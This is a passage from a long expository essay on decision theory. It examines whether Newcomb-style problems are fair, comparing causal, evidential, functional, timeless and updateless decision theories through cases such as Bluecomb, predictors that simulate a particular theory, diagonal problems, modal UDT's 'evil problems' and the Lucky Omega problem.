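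Wells supports this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes only the opaque box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue gets far richer but forgoes $1,000 every month, while Green is poor but couldn't have done better. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and looks for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, this property explains why one-boxers are rich, just as eye colour explains why Blue is.

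Bluecomb isn't decision-determined, since its mechanism refers to the agent's eyes. The brain scan is harder to classify, because Omega has to look at something to predict a choice. A defender of FDT will say it matters whether the neural property is part of what computes the choice or merely tends to accompany it. If it merely accompanies the choice, FDT also recommends taking both boxes. So Wells's analogy works against FDT only if even scanning the decision process itself is like looking at someone's eyes.

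Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor punishes two-boxers whatever their reasons. Someone who takes one box because its label comes first in the alphabet gets the million too. They add that "the problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation when we already know that the successful theory is bad. We know this about the alphabetical rule, because it does badly on almost every other problem. But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational, so a causal decision theorist can't just assume that it is.

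Lewis partly conceded this. He asked whether everyone, whatever their theory, should agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, and he found that an EDT agent can consistently refuse. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million only for whichever choice EDT condemns, and the agent believes it. One-boxing is the better choice under EDT when it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

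- EDT condemns one-boxing. Then the million is almost certain if she one-boxes and almost impossible if she two-boxes, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all.
- EDT condemns two-boxing. Then the million is almost certain if she two-boxes, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all.
- EDT is indifferent. Then the predictor never leaves a million, and EDT prefers two-boxing for the extra $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so nobody can set up this problem. An EDT agent can miss out on such a reward only if it takes her by surprise, whereas two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect. An FDT agent can use the same proof if the prediction depends on her output. This shows that the two-boxers' excuse is part of their own theory, so their opponents don't have to accept it. It doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong.

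Soares makes a bolder claim in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that if we can't criticise CDT for its choice here, it is hard to see how we could criticise any agent for any choice, since she could always plead that she is at the mercy of her decision theory. This goes too far, because a causal decision theorist can still criticise anyone who chooses badly given circumstances that the choice doesn't affect. She also has her own idea of a fair contest, in which everyone gets the same chance of good circumstances.

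Wells proposes this standard. In his simplest example, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, Watson gains $1,000 by taking it for free and Dudley loses $2,000 by paying. They had equal opportunities, so Dudley's losses do show that he chooses badly.

He then adds a predictor and a light to get a contest that EDT loses. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicts that the player will take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the bill and it predicts that she will pay. Otherwise it tosses another coin to set the light. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent's sums after looking are as follows:

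| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looked, she would pay for the box whatever she saw and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average. CDT and FDT agents both look, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average. The FDT agent does so because her output has no bearing on the coin that decided what is in the box.

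By Wells's standard, then, EDT fails a fair test, while Newcomb's problem is unfair. But his standard counts everything the agent's act doesn't cause, including the prediction, as part of her circumstances. Yudkowsky's standard treats the prediction as dependent on her decision. Each side's definition of fairness relies on its own view of what an agent controls, so neither definition can settle which view is right.

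Yudkowsky prefers the wider class because people really do try to predict each other, with some success. In his example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The rescue would cost her $20 in food and petrol, and she wants $100 for it. She isn't rewarding irrationality, and she may think of travellers simply as boxes, some of which produce $100 when she brings them to town. The example is his reply to the objection that Omega is an artificial nuisance and that the purpose of choosing is to bring about good effects, not to impress predictors.

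He argues that even a predictor 0.0001 better than chance makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong. The error wouldn't change anyone's choice in the standard Newcomb's problem, where accuracy has to exceed 0.5005, but it could change how much someone invests. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* asks whether doing well on this class of problems might mean doing worse on another. It doesn't mean doing worse on action-determined problems, because they are a special case of decision-determined ones and Gloria chooses there exactly as a CDT agent would. Whether it means doing worse elsewhere is less clear.

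### Envying a choice

Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choice is a more personal version of the argument for one-boxing. She can still envy someone's cheerful temperament, or someone's genes if Omega rewards genes.

The principle gives the right answer in Bluecomb, where Green envies Blue's eyes and would gain nothing by copying Blue's choice, and in Discrimination, where everyone makes the same choice. It is less decisive in Rachel's case. Yudkowsky says that she doesn't wish for any particular gene or way of thinking, since any trait that made her a one-boxer would do, and that what one-boxers all share is their choice. Rachel can reply that their boxes are all full too. If she copied Irene's act now, with her own box almost certainly empty, she would expect to leave with nothing.

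Yudkowsky warns that this sort of reply would also let you say that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do. The warning is reasonable, but cliff-jumpers don't start out in worse circumstances. They cause their own injuries, and CDT tells them not to jump.

The principle also faces difficulties outside Newcomb's problem. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) gives a method for constructing a problem that defeats any given decision theory, which we can call XDT. The agent may take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if XDT permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it otherwise.

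| What XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT agent gets | Agent who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Takes the opaque box, gets $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Takes the transparent box, gets $1,000 |
| Either | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | Always takes the transparent box, gets $1,000 |

In the last row an XDT agent can match the other agent by taking the transparent box, but following XDT doesn't guarantee that she will. Adding an exception to XDT for this problem doesn't help, since the amended theory is a new theory and the recipe works on that too.

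Unlike Discrimination, this problem only requires the organiser to work out what XDT permits, not which theory the agent follows. Everyone then faces the same boxes. The problem therefore seems to meet Yudkowsky's condition, because its mechanism refers to a theory and not to any property of the agent. Rachel's defence also fails if it is about what is physically in the boxes, since agents with different theories are offered the same money. If XDT permits only the transparent box, other people take $2,000 that XDT's followers could also have taken.

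If XDT is FDT, an FDT agent can say that the opaque box would have been empty if her algorithm had told her to take it, so the $2,000 was never available to her. This sounds a lot like Rachel's argument. Skalse considers a related reply, that XDT's followers are right to take the transparent box because they get $1,000 that way and nothing otherwise. But an agent who follows a different theory is presumably right to take the opaque box, so what is rational would depend on which theory you already follow.

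One could also say that the two agents face different problems, because each knows which theory it follows and so they have different beliefs about what will follow from each choice. Skalse finds this plausible but notes that a CDT agent and an EDT agent who know their own theories also have different beliefs about what is in Newcomb's opaque box. If that means they face different problems, one-boxers can't use their greater winnings to show that they chose better. Yudkowsky's original $20 case is similar to the recipe, because Omega again checks what one named algorithm outputs, whoever finds the bill. Problems of this kind can put one theory at a disadvantage while treating every agent's choice alike.

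### The 2026 dispute over who gets more utility

In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog disputed the claim that FDT gets its followers more utility. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor that puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing for anyone who would one-box, so the two-boxers end up richer. FDT's defenders will call this unfair because it rewards people for something that follows from their decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also ties money to a verdict in a decision problem.

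"Precisely" is too strong, because the money in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent does with the boxes in front of her, while in the new case it depends on what she would do with other boxes, and nothing she does now affects it. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside a nearly identical case. They call a problem fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and they concede that no theory does best in every unfair problem. A causal decision theorist will reply that nothing she does now gets her the million in Newcomb's problem either, which brings back the original disagreement.

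The stronger part of the objection is that each theory does best by its own measure of success. FDT's defenders could say that FDT gets the most of the utility that depends on one's decision algorithm. But as Bentham's Bulldog points out, CDT's defenders can then say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and EDT's defenders that EDT gets the most evidentially.

*Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe, develops a causal measure of this kind. Chloe complains that it isn't fair to compare their winnings when Erica had more money in front of her. She decides that the sign of a rational choice is the wealth it creates, not the wealth the chooser ends up with. By that measure, two-boxing always wins by $1,000. FDT's defenders can correctly reply that they are counting ordinary dollars, but they still have to choose which problems to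 count them in.

One commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong replied that, for any decision theory, you can invent a world that rewards people for rejecting it, which is why people call such cases unfair. The commenter added that FDT's advantage is in fair cases, such as the desert rescue. This reply answers the example of the two-boxers' million, but not the complaint that FDT's supporters chose the definition of "fair".

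Bentham's Bulldog also says that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion case, because they smoke less and so have better health on average. Another commenter proposed comparing whole populations, counting smoking as +1 and cancer as −10. That is the right comparison, because if two populations start with equally many lesions, the one that follows EDT gets just as much cancer and loses the benefit of smoking.

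The remaining disagreement is about whether a good disposition makes the resulting act rational. Suppose a predictor blackmails only people who would pay $100 to make the blackmail stop. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that it is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but holds that once the blackmail has started, paying is rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a clearer example of a good disposition that leads to irrational acts, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. But the demon punishes a trait, whatever its victims choose, so this example can't show that a good disposition can also lead to irrational acts when only choices matter. The blackmail case is more relevant, and so is Bomb, where, according to FDT, an agent should take a box that she knows will kill her.

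Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One LessWrong commenter objected that this wins the argument by definition. Another, who ranked EDT above FDT and FDT above CDT, considered it wishful thinking to insist that a rational agent's choices must be consistent over time.

A third raised a good point in defence of CDT. If an agent can decide before the prediction to follow FDT, that decision binds her causally, and a CDT agent would want to make it. It isn't obvious why a thought experiment should let her bind herself in that way but not in any other. FDT's advantage is therefore clearest when the agent had no chance to prepare.

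### When the agent sees the prediction first

In Newcomb's problem and the orphanage case, the agent chooses without knowing what Omega predicted. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, she can see the prediction, and it becomes harder to say what Omega's rule is. This difficulty came up in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a forum thread that turned to a transparent-box problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Imagine an agent who takes both boxes if she sees the million and only the big box if she sees that it's empty. If Omega fills the big box when it predicts she will take only that box, and leaves it empty when it predicts she will take both, then either prediction will be wrong, however clever Omega is.

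The opposite agent one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it's empty. Whichever prediction Omega makes about her will come true, so her policy doesn't determine what she gets, and Omega needs some further reason to fill the box or leave it empty. A reader of Yudkowsky's paper concluded that the transparent version isn't decision-determined.

Drescher's rule avoids both difficulties. Omega predicts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, and fills the box if she would take only that one. It does not predict what she would do if she saw an empty box.

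| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Correct predictions of her actual choice | What she gets under Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | None | $0 |

The same thing happens if the agent walks past the orphanage before she finds the $20 bill. If she would pick up the bill only when the orphanage is standing, Omega can't bomb the orphanage exactly when she will pick up the bill. It can bomb the orphanage if she would pick up the bill after seeing the building intact. She then sees a ruin and leaves the bill, so Omega has punished her for something she never does.

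This repair makes fairness harder to define. Yudkowsky's definition lets the mechanism depend only on decisions that the agent really faces, but an agent who finds an empty box or a ruined orphanage never faces the decision that Omega looked at. To count these problems as decision-determined, FDT's defenders have to widen the definition to include what she would do on inputs she never receives. But then it might also be fair to pay people for what they would do in some other Newcomb's problem, which is the case the defenders wanted to exclude. They could allow only inputs that belong to the same dilemma, but they would then need to explain what makes two inputs part of the same dilemma.

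## Problems built by simulating one particular theory

Yudkowsky's definition of fairness excludes problems that single out a theory. In 2012 the forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* described two problems that seem to meet this definition but still leave TDT agents worse off than everyone else. In both, Omega simulates a TDT agent beforehand and fills the boxes according to what the simulated agent does, without checking which theory the real agent follows.

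### The two-box and ten-box cases

In the two-box case, Omega tells the agent that before she came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both.

A TDT agent reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same algorithm on the same input, so it chooses as she does. She gets $1 million if that algorithm outputs "one-box" and $1,000 if it outputs "two-box", so she one-boxes.

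A CDT agent takes both boxes because she can't affect what is in them. An EDT agent works out that the simulated TDT agent one-boxed and that box B is therefore full. Once she is certain of that, her own choice is no longer evidence about box B, so she takes both boxes too. Each agent gets $1,001,000.

The gap can be much wider than $1,000, because the TDT agent one-boxes whenever box A holds less than $1,000,000. If box A holds $999,999, she gets $1,000,000 and everyone else gets $1,999,999.

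In the ten-box case, exactly one box holds $1 million and the agent may take only one. Omega has put the money in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number.

The TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore the smallest of the probabilities with which she picks each of the ten boxes. These sum to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 0.1, and she reaches 0.1 by choosing uniformly at random. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, and the money is in box 1. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and win for certain. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.001, while the others still win every time.

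The TDT agent can also follow the reasoning. She knows the million is in box 1 and still picks at random, so nine times out of ten she takes a box she knows is empty. If her algorithm returned "box 1", the simulated agent would have taken box 1 too, and Omega would have put the money in box 2.

The result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule, because everyone would have a 10% chance if Omega broke ties at random. One commenter suggested making Omega estimate the probabilities from repeated simulations, so that chance fluctuations would decide which box came last. The post's author answered that Omega could read the code and prove that the probabilities are equal, or treat statistically insignificant differences as ties.

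Both cases seem decision-determined. In the two-box case, anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000, whatever decision theory she follows. Gloria, who knows what each decision pays and chooses the best one, would take both. So the CDT agent makes the same choice as Gloria here, but the TDT agent doesn't.

The TDT agent denies that taking both boxes would pay her $1,001,000. She thinks that if she took both, the simulated agent would have done so too and box B would be empty. The two agents in Yudkowsky's original $20 case disagree in the same way about what would happen if the LDT agent picked up the bill.

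An agent can come last and still do well, though. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, box B is empty and everyone gets $1,000, so CDT ties for first place in its own version of the two-box case. TDT comes last in its own version but gets a million dollars.

### Whether TDT agents face the same problem

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* objected that TDT agents don't face the same problem as everyone else. Omega has said that it simulated a TDT agent, so anyone who follows another theory knows that she isn't the simulated one. A TDT agent can't rule out that she is. She lacks this information because of the theory she follows, and no decision she makes would provide it.

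The difference is real, but Yudkowsky's definition concerns the mechanism that sets the payoffs, not what each agent can infer from knowing her own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's later definition requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate, and the TDT agent's beliefs are accurate, though less complete than a CDT agent's. Another commenter drew the natural conclusion that this is a kind of unfairness the definition doesn't cover.

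Some replies question whether the story makes sense. If the simulated agent hears Omega's speech about an earlier simulation, then either Omega is lying to it or there was an earlier simulation whose agent also heard the speech, and so on without end. If Omega says something different to the simulated agent, the two agents have different inputs and may choose differently. But Omega can avoid both problems by telling each agent that it may be a simulation. Omega also doesn't need simulations within simulations, because it only needs to know which boxes the simulated agent would take and never has to fill any boxes for it.

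Another commenter argued that TDT wins if we count the simulated agent's money. The simulated and real TDT agents would together get $2,000,000, while a CDT agent would get $1,001,000. But Omega can stop the simulation once the simulated agent has chosen, and then nobody gets the simulated agent's million.

The post's author also asked whether a TDT agent who expected such problems would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. That would be awkward for TDT, because its followers are supposed never to need such a change. One reply was that the simulated agent would change too and then take both boxes, leaving the real agent with $1,000. This is correct if the simulation includes the moment when the agent learns that she will face the problem. But if Omega only simulates an unmodified TDT agent in front of the boxes, an agent who changed earlier gets $1,001,000, and TDT would recommend the change.

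### An agent with one changed comment

If the trouble is that a TDT agent might be the simulation, she could look for evidence that she isn't. Suppose Alice and Bob are two TDT programs whose code is identical except for a comment giving each program's name. The comment has no effect on what the program does. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice has to one-box, because the simulation has exactly her code and her input. Bob can see that his code differs from the simulated code, so he knows he isn't the simulation. He predicts that the simulated Alice one-boxed, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

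This looks like cheating, since the two programs work in the same way. It also threatens one of TDT's main attractions, that its followers cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. If Bob can use a trivial difference to treat Alice's choice as separate from his own, he may defect against her. The post's author worried that TDT agents would cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

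The commenter who invented Alice and Bob had a good answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each see an opponent who is identical to them except for a comment. Their situations are symmetrical, so their shared algorithm gives both of them the same output. In the two-box case, the simulated Alice sees a copy of Alice, while Bob sees someone else. Bob runs the same algorithm on a different input, so it can return a different output. An agent built this way cooperates with near-copies and still takes both boxes when she can prove she isn't the simulation.

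But the trick doesn't help Alice, and any program is in her position when Omega simulates that exact program. If Omega instead withholds the code and reveals only that it simulated some TDT agent, Bob can't tell whether he is the simulation, so he one-boxes.

In the ten-box case, the agent's chance of winning depends heavily on what Omega reveals. Suppose Omega draws the simulated agent at random from many versions of TDT, shows that agent the code of another random version, and later shows the simulated agent's code to the real one. Each version can adopt an unlucky number from 1 to 10 and always make that box its least likely choice. The money is then in the box with the simulated agent's unlucky number. A real agent with a different number reads the code and takes that box almost every time. If the numbers match, which happens one time in ten, she wins just under 10% of the time, because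 that box must remain her least likely choice. Her overall chance is about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%.

If Omega keeps the code secret, the versions can still split into two groups, one that always takes box 1 and one that always takes box 2. The money is in box 2 if Omega simulated a member of the first group and in box 1 if it simulated a member of the second. A TDT agent then wins half the time, and so does a CDT agent, who has no better information. But if Omega simulates a version that picks its group afresh on each run, that version takes boxes 1 and 2 half the time each, so the money goes in box 3. Everyone except the TDT agents can work this out, and the TDT agents never win because they stick to boxes 1 and 2.

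### Tossing a coin to decide whom to simulate

Another variant removes the suspicion that Omega is singling out TDT. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if tails. Omega then fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxed.

The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty after heads and full after tails. A real TDT agent takes one box and averages (0 + 1,000,000)/2 = $500,000. A real CDT agent takes both and averages (1,000 + 1,001,000)/2 = $501,000. (The commenter who described this version in the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* gave $500,500 for CDT, which is an arithmetical slip.)

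The CDT agent wins $1,000 more than the TDT agent, even though Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. But the TDT agent wouldn't gain by imitating her. The table gives the average winnings of a theory's followers, depending on what both theories recommend.

| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| This theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

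A theory's followers are $499,000 better off if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. The CDT agent does slightly better than the TDT agent because she gets half the benefit of TDT's one-boxing, while the TDT agent bears half the cost of CDT's two-boxing. A second commenter described the CDT agent as making a stupid mistake that costs her less than it costs the TDT agent. The CDT agent will answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that taking both boxes gives her another $1,000.

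This version also weakens the reply that only a TDT agent could be the simulation, since a CDT agent could be too. It mainly shows that getting as much as you can is different from getting more than everyone else. A TDT agent can do the first without the second, even when Omega treats both theories alike. Anyone who argues against CDT because one-boxers end up richer therefore has to say which comparison matters. The comparison that favours TDT here is between what its followers get and what they would get if it recommended something else, but a causal decision theorist doesn't accept that comparison.

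### Repairing the definition

Commenters suggested several ways to exclude these problems. The simplest is to call a problem unfair if Omega simulates a particular theory instead of the agent in front of it. This rule excludes all the cases above but keeps Newcomb's problem. It also excludes Yudkowsky's original $20 case, which he considers unfair anyway. But Omega might run a calculation that amounts to simulating TDT without being labelled as TDT, and this may be very hard to detect.

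A commenter also suggested testing whether a problem is fair by imagining an agent who chooses by tossing a coin that Omega can predict perfectly. The problem would be fair if she got exactly what a reasoning agent who made the same choice would get. The commenter soon withdrew this test because it fails when another player's decision depends on whether the agent is trying to predict that player, as can happen in a prisoner's dilemma.

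A third commenter thought it more useful to ask which problems agents will really face. That test probably favours TDT, because people often try to predict what the person they are dealing with will do, but they have little reason to predict what a follower of some theory would do and then pay somebody else based on the prediction. The test also makes the case for TDT depend on how common different problems are, and no longer on a claim that TDT does best at every fair problem.

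### Every deterministic algorithm has such a problem

Any theory XDT can take TDT's place in these constructions, as in Skalse's recipe. In the ten-box case, an XDT agent then wins at most 10% of the time, while anyone with enough computing power to simulate XDT wins for certain. One commenter concluded that no decision theory can be best, and others compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, computable set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Adding that statement as an axiom produces another such statement, much as amending XDT gives Omega a new theory to simulate.

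The simplest version is called a diagonal problem. The agent picks one of a finite number of options, and Omega penalises her if her decision matches XDT's decision in this problem. For example, Omega might bomb the orphanage if it predicts that she will do with the $20 bill whatever an XDT agent would do. An XDT agent then loses the orphanage whether she picks up the bill or leaves it. Anyone who does the opposite saves the children, and is also $20 richer if the XDT agent would leave the bill.

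Every deterministic algorithm faces a problem like this, because it returns at most one output for a given input. Omega gives XDT a description of the problem that includes XDT's own code, then attaches the penalty to whichever option XDT returns. A real XDT agent receives the same description and returns the same option, so she always incurs the penalty. Someone who works out what XDT returns can avoid the penalty by choosing another option. An algorithm that never finishes is no better off, because it never makes a choice. Like Skalse's problem, this one counts as decision-determined.

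The argument fails if XDT can use private random bits, such as coin tosses that Omega can neither see nor reproduce. With *n* options, XDT can choose each with probability 1/*n*. Omega's simulation of XDT then makes an independent random choice, which matches the agent's decision with probability 1/*n*. No agent can do better, because every option is equally likely to come up in the simulation.

With the $20 bill there are two options, so randomising reduces an XDT agent's chance of losing the orphanage from 1 to ½. It also raises other agents' chance from 0 to ½, because they can no longer tell what Omega's simulation did. The gap between XDT agents and the others therefore closes partly because the others do worse. An XDT agent also leaves the bill about half the time, which costs her about $10 on average.

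Randomising works here only because the penalty depends on a single random choice. Private bits hide which option the agent will draw, but they don't hide her odds. In the ten-box case, Omega works from the odds themselves, so the TDT agent loses out even though she randomises perfectly. How much private bits help depends on how Omega uses the odds:

- Omega copies the agent, runs the copies many times, and penalises her if her odds match some stated odds, such as 50–50. She knows which odds to avoid, so she uses others.
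- Omega works out XDT's odds and penalises the agent in proportion to how likely XDT was to make her decision. If XDT gives every option the same odds, everyone does equally well.
- Omega works out both the agent's odds and XDT's, and penalises her if they match. An XDT agent's odds always match XDT's, so ordinary private bits don't help.

An XDT agent can escape the last of these if, before Omega copies her, she gets a random password that all her copies will share and Omega can't read. She uses the password to choose which odds to adopt, so all her copies adopt the same odds. Omega's separate run of XDT doesn't have the password, so it will very probably adopt different ones.

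It is reasonable to object that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The defence is that Newcomb's problem survives, because an agent with a secret password can still one-box and be perfectly predictable if she wants to be. The cost is that the theory now does best only where agents can keep a secret from Omega. If Omega can read everything, it can always build a problem that defeats her. (Randomising also matters when the penalty follows the agent's own choice, as in the case of Death.)

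Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proved a similar result in which Omega doesn't simulate any theory. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The belief-forming part gives every option a nonzero probability of being chosen, because otherwise it couldn't calculate what to expect from that option. There are *n* boxes. Omega knows these probabilities and puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which the agent gives a probability of at most 1/*n*. There is always at least one such box.

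The agent knows Omega's rule and her own probabilities, so she knows where the prize is. But she thinks there is at most a 1/*n* chance that she will take that box, so she expects to make a choice that looks bad by her own standards with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*. Becoming more confident that she will take the winning box doesn't help, because once the probability of her taking it exceeds 1/*n*, the prize is in a different box.

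Hoang notes that this result doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined to maximise its reward in an unknown environment. The AIXI framework doesn't let rewards depend on the agent's uncertainty about its own choices. Hoang finds this unrealistic, since a real agent is part of the world and something else in the world might study the agent. On Hoang's view, a procedure may always choose the option with the highest conditional expected value on many problems, but no procedure can do so on all of them. This doesn't imply that all theories are equally good, since a theory that fails only on problems built around it may still be better than one that also fails elsewhere.

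### Modal UDT and evil problems

If no theory can be best on every fair problem, there might still be a weaker sense in which one is as good as possible. Benja Fallenstein found one using provability logic, a formal language for statements about what the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove. The theory, modal UDT, is a mathematical model of updateless decision theory. Its agent reasons about a precisely defined problem as follows:

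1. Start with the best outcome. For each available action in turn, look for a proof that taking it leads to that outcome.
2. On finding such a proof, take that action.
3. Otherwise, move to the next-best outcome and search again.
4. If there are no proofs for any outcome, take a default action.

No real computer could complete this search, since it covers infinitely many possible proofs. Newcomb's problem illustrates how it works when Omega runs the agent's own algorithm to decide whether to fill the box. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. No such proof exists, because if it did, she would take that action and get $1,001,000, which is impossible when Omega's run of her algorithm always has the same output as her own. She next finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so she one-boxes.

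The result covers provably extensional problems, those where the axioms prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This is a mathematical version of fairness. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* recounts that for every such problem, there is some true statement φ (phi) such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if it may use φ as an extra axiom.

To see why, let φ list the outcome of each action. The agent can then prove what the best action leads to, and her search finds that proof before any proof about a worse outcome. She can't prove anything false, since everything she assumes is true.

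Each problem has a suitable φ, but no single φ works for every problem, as evil problems show. Suppose an agent may take one of two boxes. Omega works out which box modal UDT takes in this problem, then puts $1 million in that box and $2 million in the other. Every agent faces the same boxes, so the problem is fair in the mathematical sense.

The modal UDT agent can prove that whichever box she takes will contain $1 million, because she takes the box Omega expects. She finds no proof that she will get $2 million, so she takes the box on the left, which comes first in her search. Anyone who takes the box on the right gets $2 million.

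She takes the left box, but the axioms can't prove that she will, so she can't use that fact to work out that the right box holds more. Suppose the axioms did prove that she takes the left box. They would then also prove the statement "if I take the right box, I get $2 million", because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. She would find that proof and take the right box, so the axioms would have proved something false, which they never do.

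If you add this true but unprovable fact as φ, the resulting agent knows that the right box holds $2 million and takes it. But she runs a different algorithm from the one Omega simulated, and Omega can build another evil problem around hers.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem by comparing modal UDT with a particular rival agent. If the axioms plus φ can prove the rival's action and outcome, modal UDT does at least as well, because it either reaches the proof that the rival's action leads to the rival's outcome or has already stopped at an outcome that is at least as good. According to a comment on the post, φ needn't be tailored to the problem in detail. A strong enough statement about the consistency of arithmetic is sufficient, although the strength required varies between problems.

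This suggests a charitable explanation of evil problems, which is that the winner knows something the modal UDT agent doesn't, but isn't wiser than she is. The explanation works for the two boxes above, but less well in the two-box case if Omega simulates the version of modal UDT that has the extra information. Suppose φ implied that a rival gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Then φ would imply that the simulated agent one-boxed, and so that our agent one-boxes too. She could then prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, again because the "if" part is false, and she would take both. The simulated agent would do the same, and φ would be false. So no true φ gives her this information.

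The theorem also applies only when the mechanism runs the agent's algorithm, which excludes some of the problems that matter most here. It needn't hold if Omega predicts the agent by looking for a proof. One problem might offer a reward if arithmetic can prove that she goes left, and another if it can prove that she goes right. An agent who always goes left wins the first and one who always goes right wins the second, but no agent of the kind this logic describes, who decides by what is provable, can win both. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so such an agent would get the same answer to every question in both problems and act the same way in both. Arithmetic can prove this. To win both, she would have to provably go left in one and right in the other. Arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do if it is consistent.

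### Losing to a program when nobody is aiming at you

In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, Omega may run the agent's own program purely by chance, whereas in most of the cases so far it sets out to simulate a particular theory. A programmer writes a general-purpose agent that reasons about how to benefit her, and she submits it to Omega. Omega picks a program X at random from all programs up to a certain length, and the submitted program plays a prisoner's dilemma against X. The programmer gets the most if only X cooperates, less if both cooperate, less still if neither does, and nothing if only her program cooperates. Before they play, Omega truthfully tells the submitted program whether X has the same code, but it always tells X "yes".

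The agent receives "yes". The theories then give the following advice:

| Theory | Reasoning | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with uncertainty about which program she is | X always hears "yes" and the submitted program almost never does, so she is almost certainly X | Cooperate |
| FDT | Her output settles what X does, and may or may not also settle what the submitted program does | Cooperate |
| UDT | The best program to submit is one that never cooperates | Defect |

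The programmer would do better to submit a simple program that always defects. Submitting it doesn't affect which X Omega draws, and against any given X it earns more than cooperating would. Even theories that recommend cooperating imply this. The reason is the same as in the two-box case. If X is a copy of the reasoning agent, it cooperates, and a program that always defects gains the most from that cooperation. Nobody designed the problem to hurt reasoning agents, so ruling out problems in which Omega targets a theory wouldn't prevent this loss.

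The CDT row also complicates the coin-flip case. If a CDT agent in that case thought she might be the simulation and cared how much the real agent received, she would have a causal reason to one-box. The $501,000 figure assumes that she gives no weight to the possibility of being the simulation.

One commenter on the *Lucky Omega Problem* saw no paradox in the conflicting advice, since cooperating is best given that X matches the agent, while defecting is best on average over all the programs Omega might have drawn. The commenter leaned towards acting on what the agent knows after hearing "yes", but thought other decision theorists could reasonably disagree. Another commenter thought UDT's answer was right and saw nothing strange about it. They disagree about whether an agent should still give weight to draws that she now knows Omega didn't make.

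## Penalties for what the algorithm would do in a situation that may never arise

A counterfactual predictor acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as Omega does under Drescher's rule for transparent boxes.

In the original Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent passes up $1,000 without seeing what Omega has done. With a counterfactual predictor, she may see what the predictor has done, and FDT can still require her to choose as if that were unsettled. She then makes a sacrifice for the sake of situations she knows she isn't in. Critics' most striking examples against FDT work this way.

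### Two full boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million. She gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. A CDT agent takes both. So does an EDT agent, because her choice can't be evidence about a million she can already see. An FDT agent takes one.

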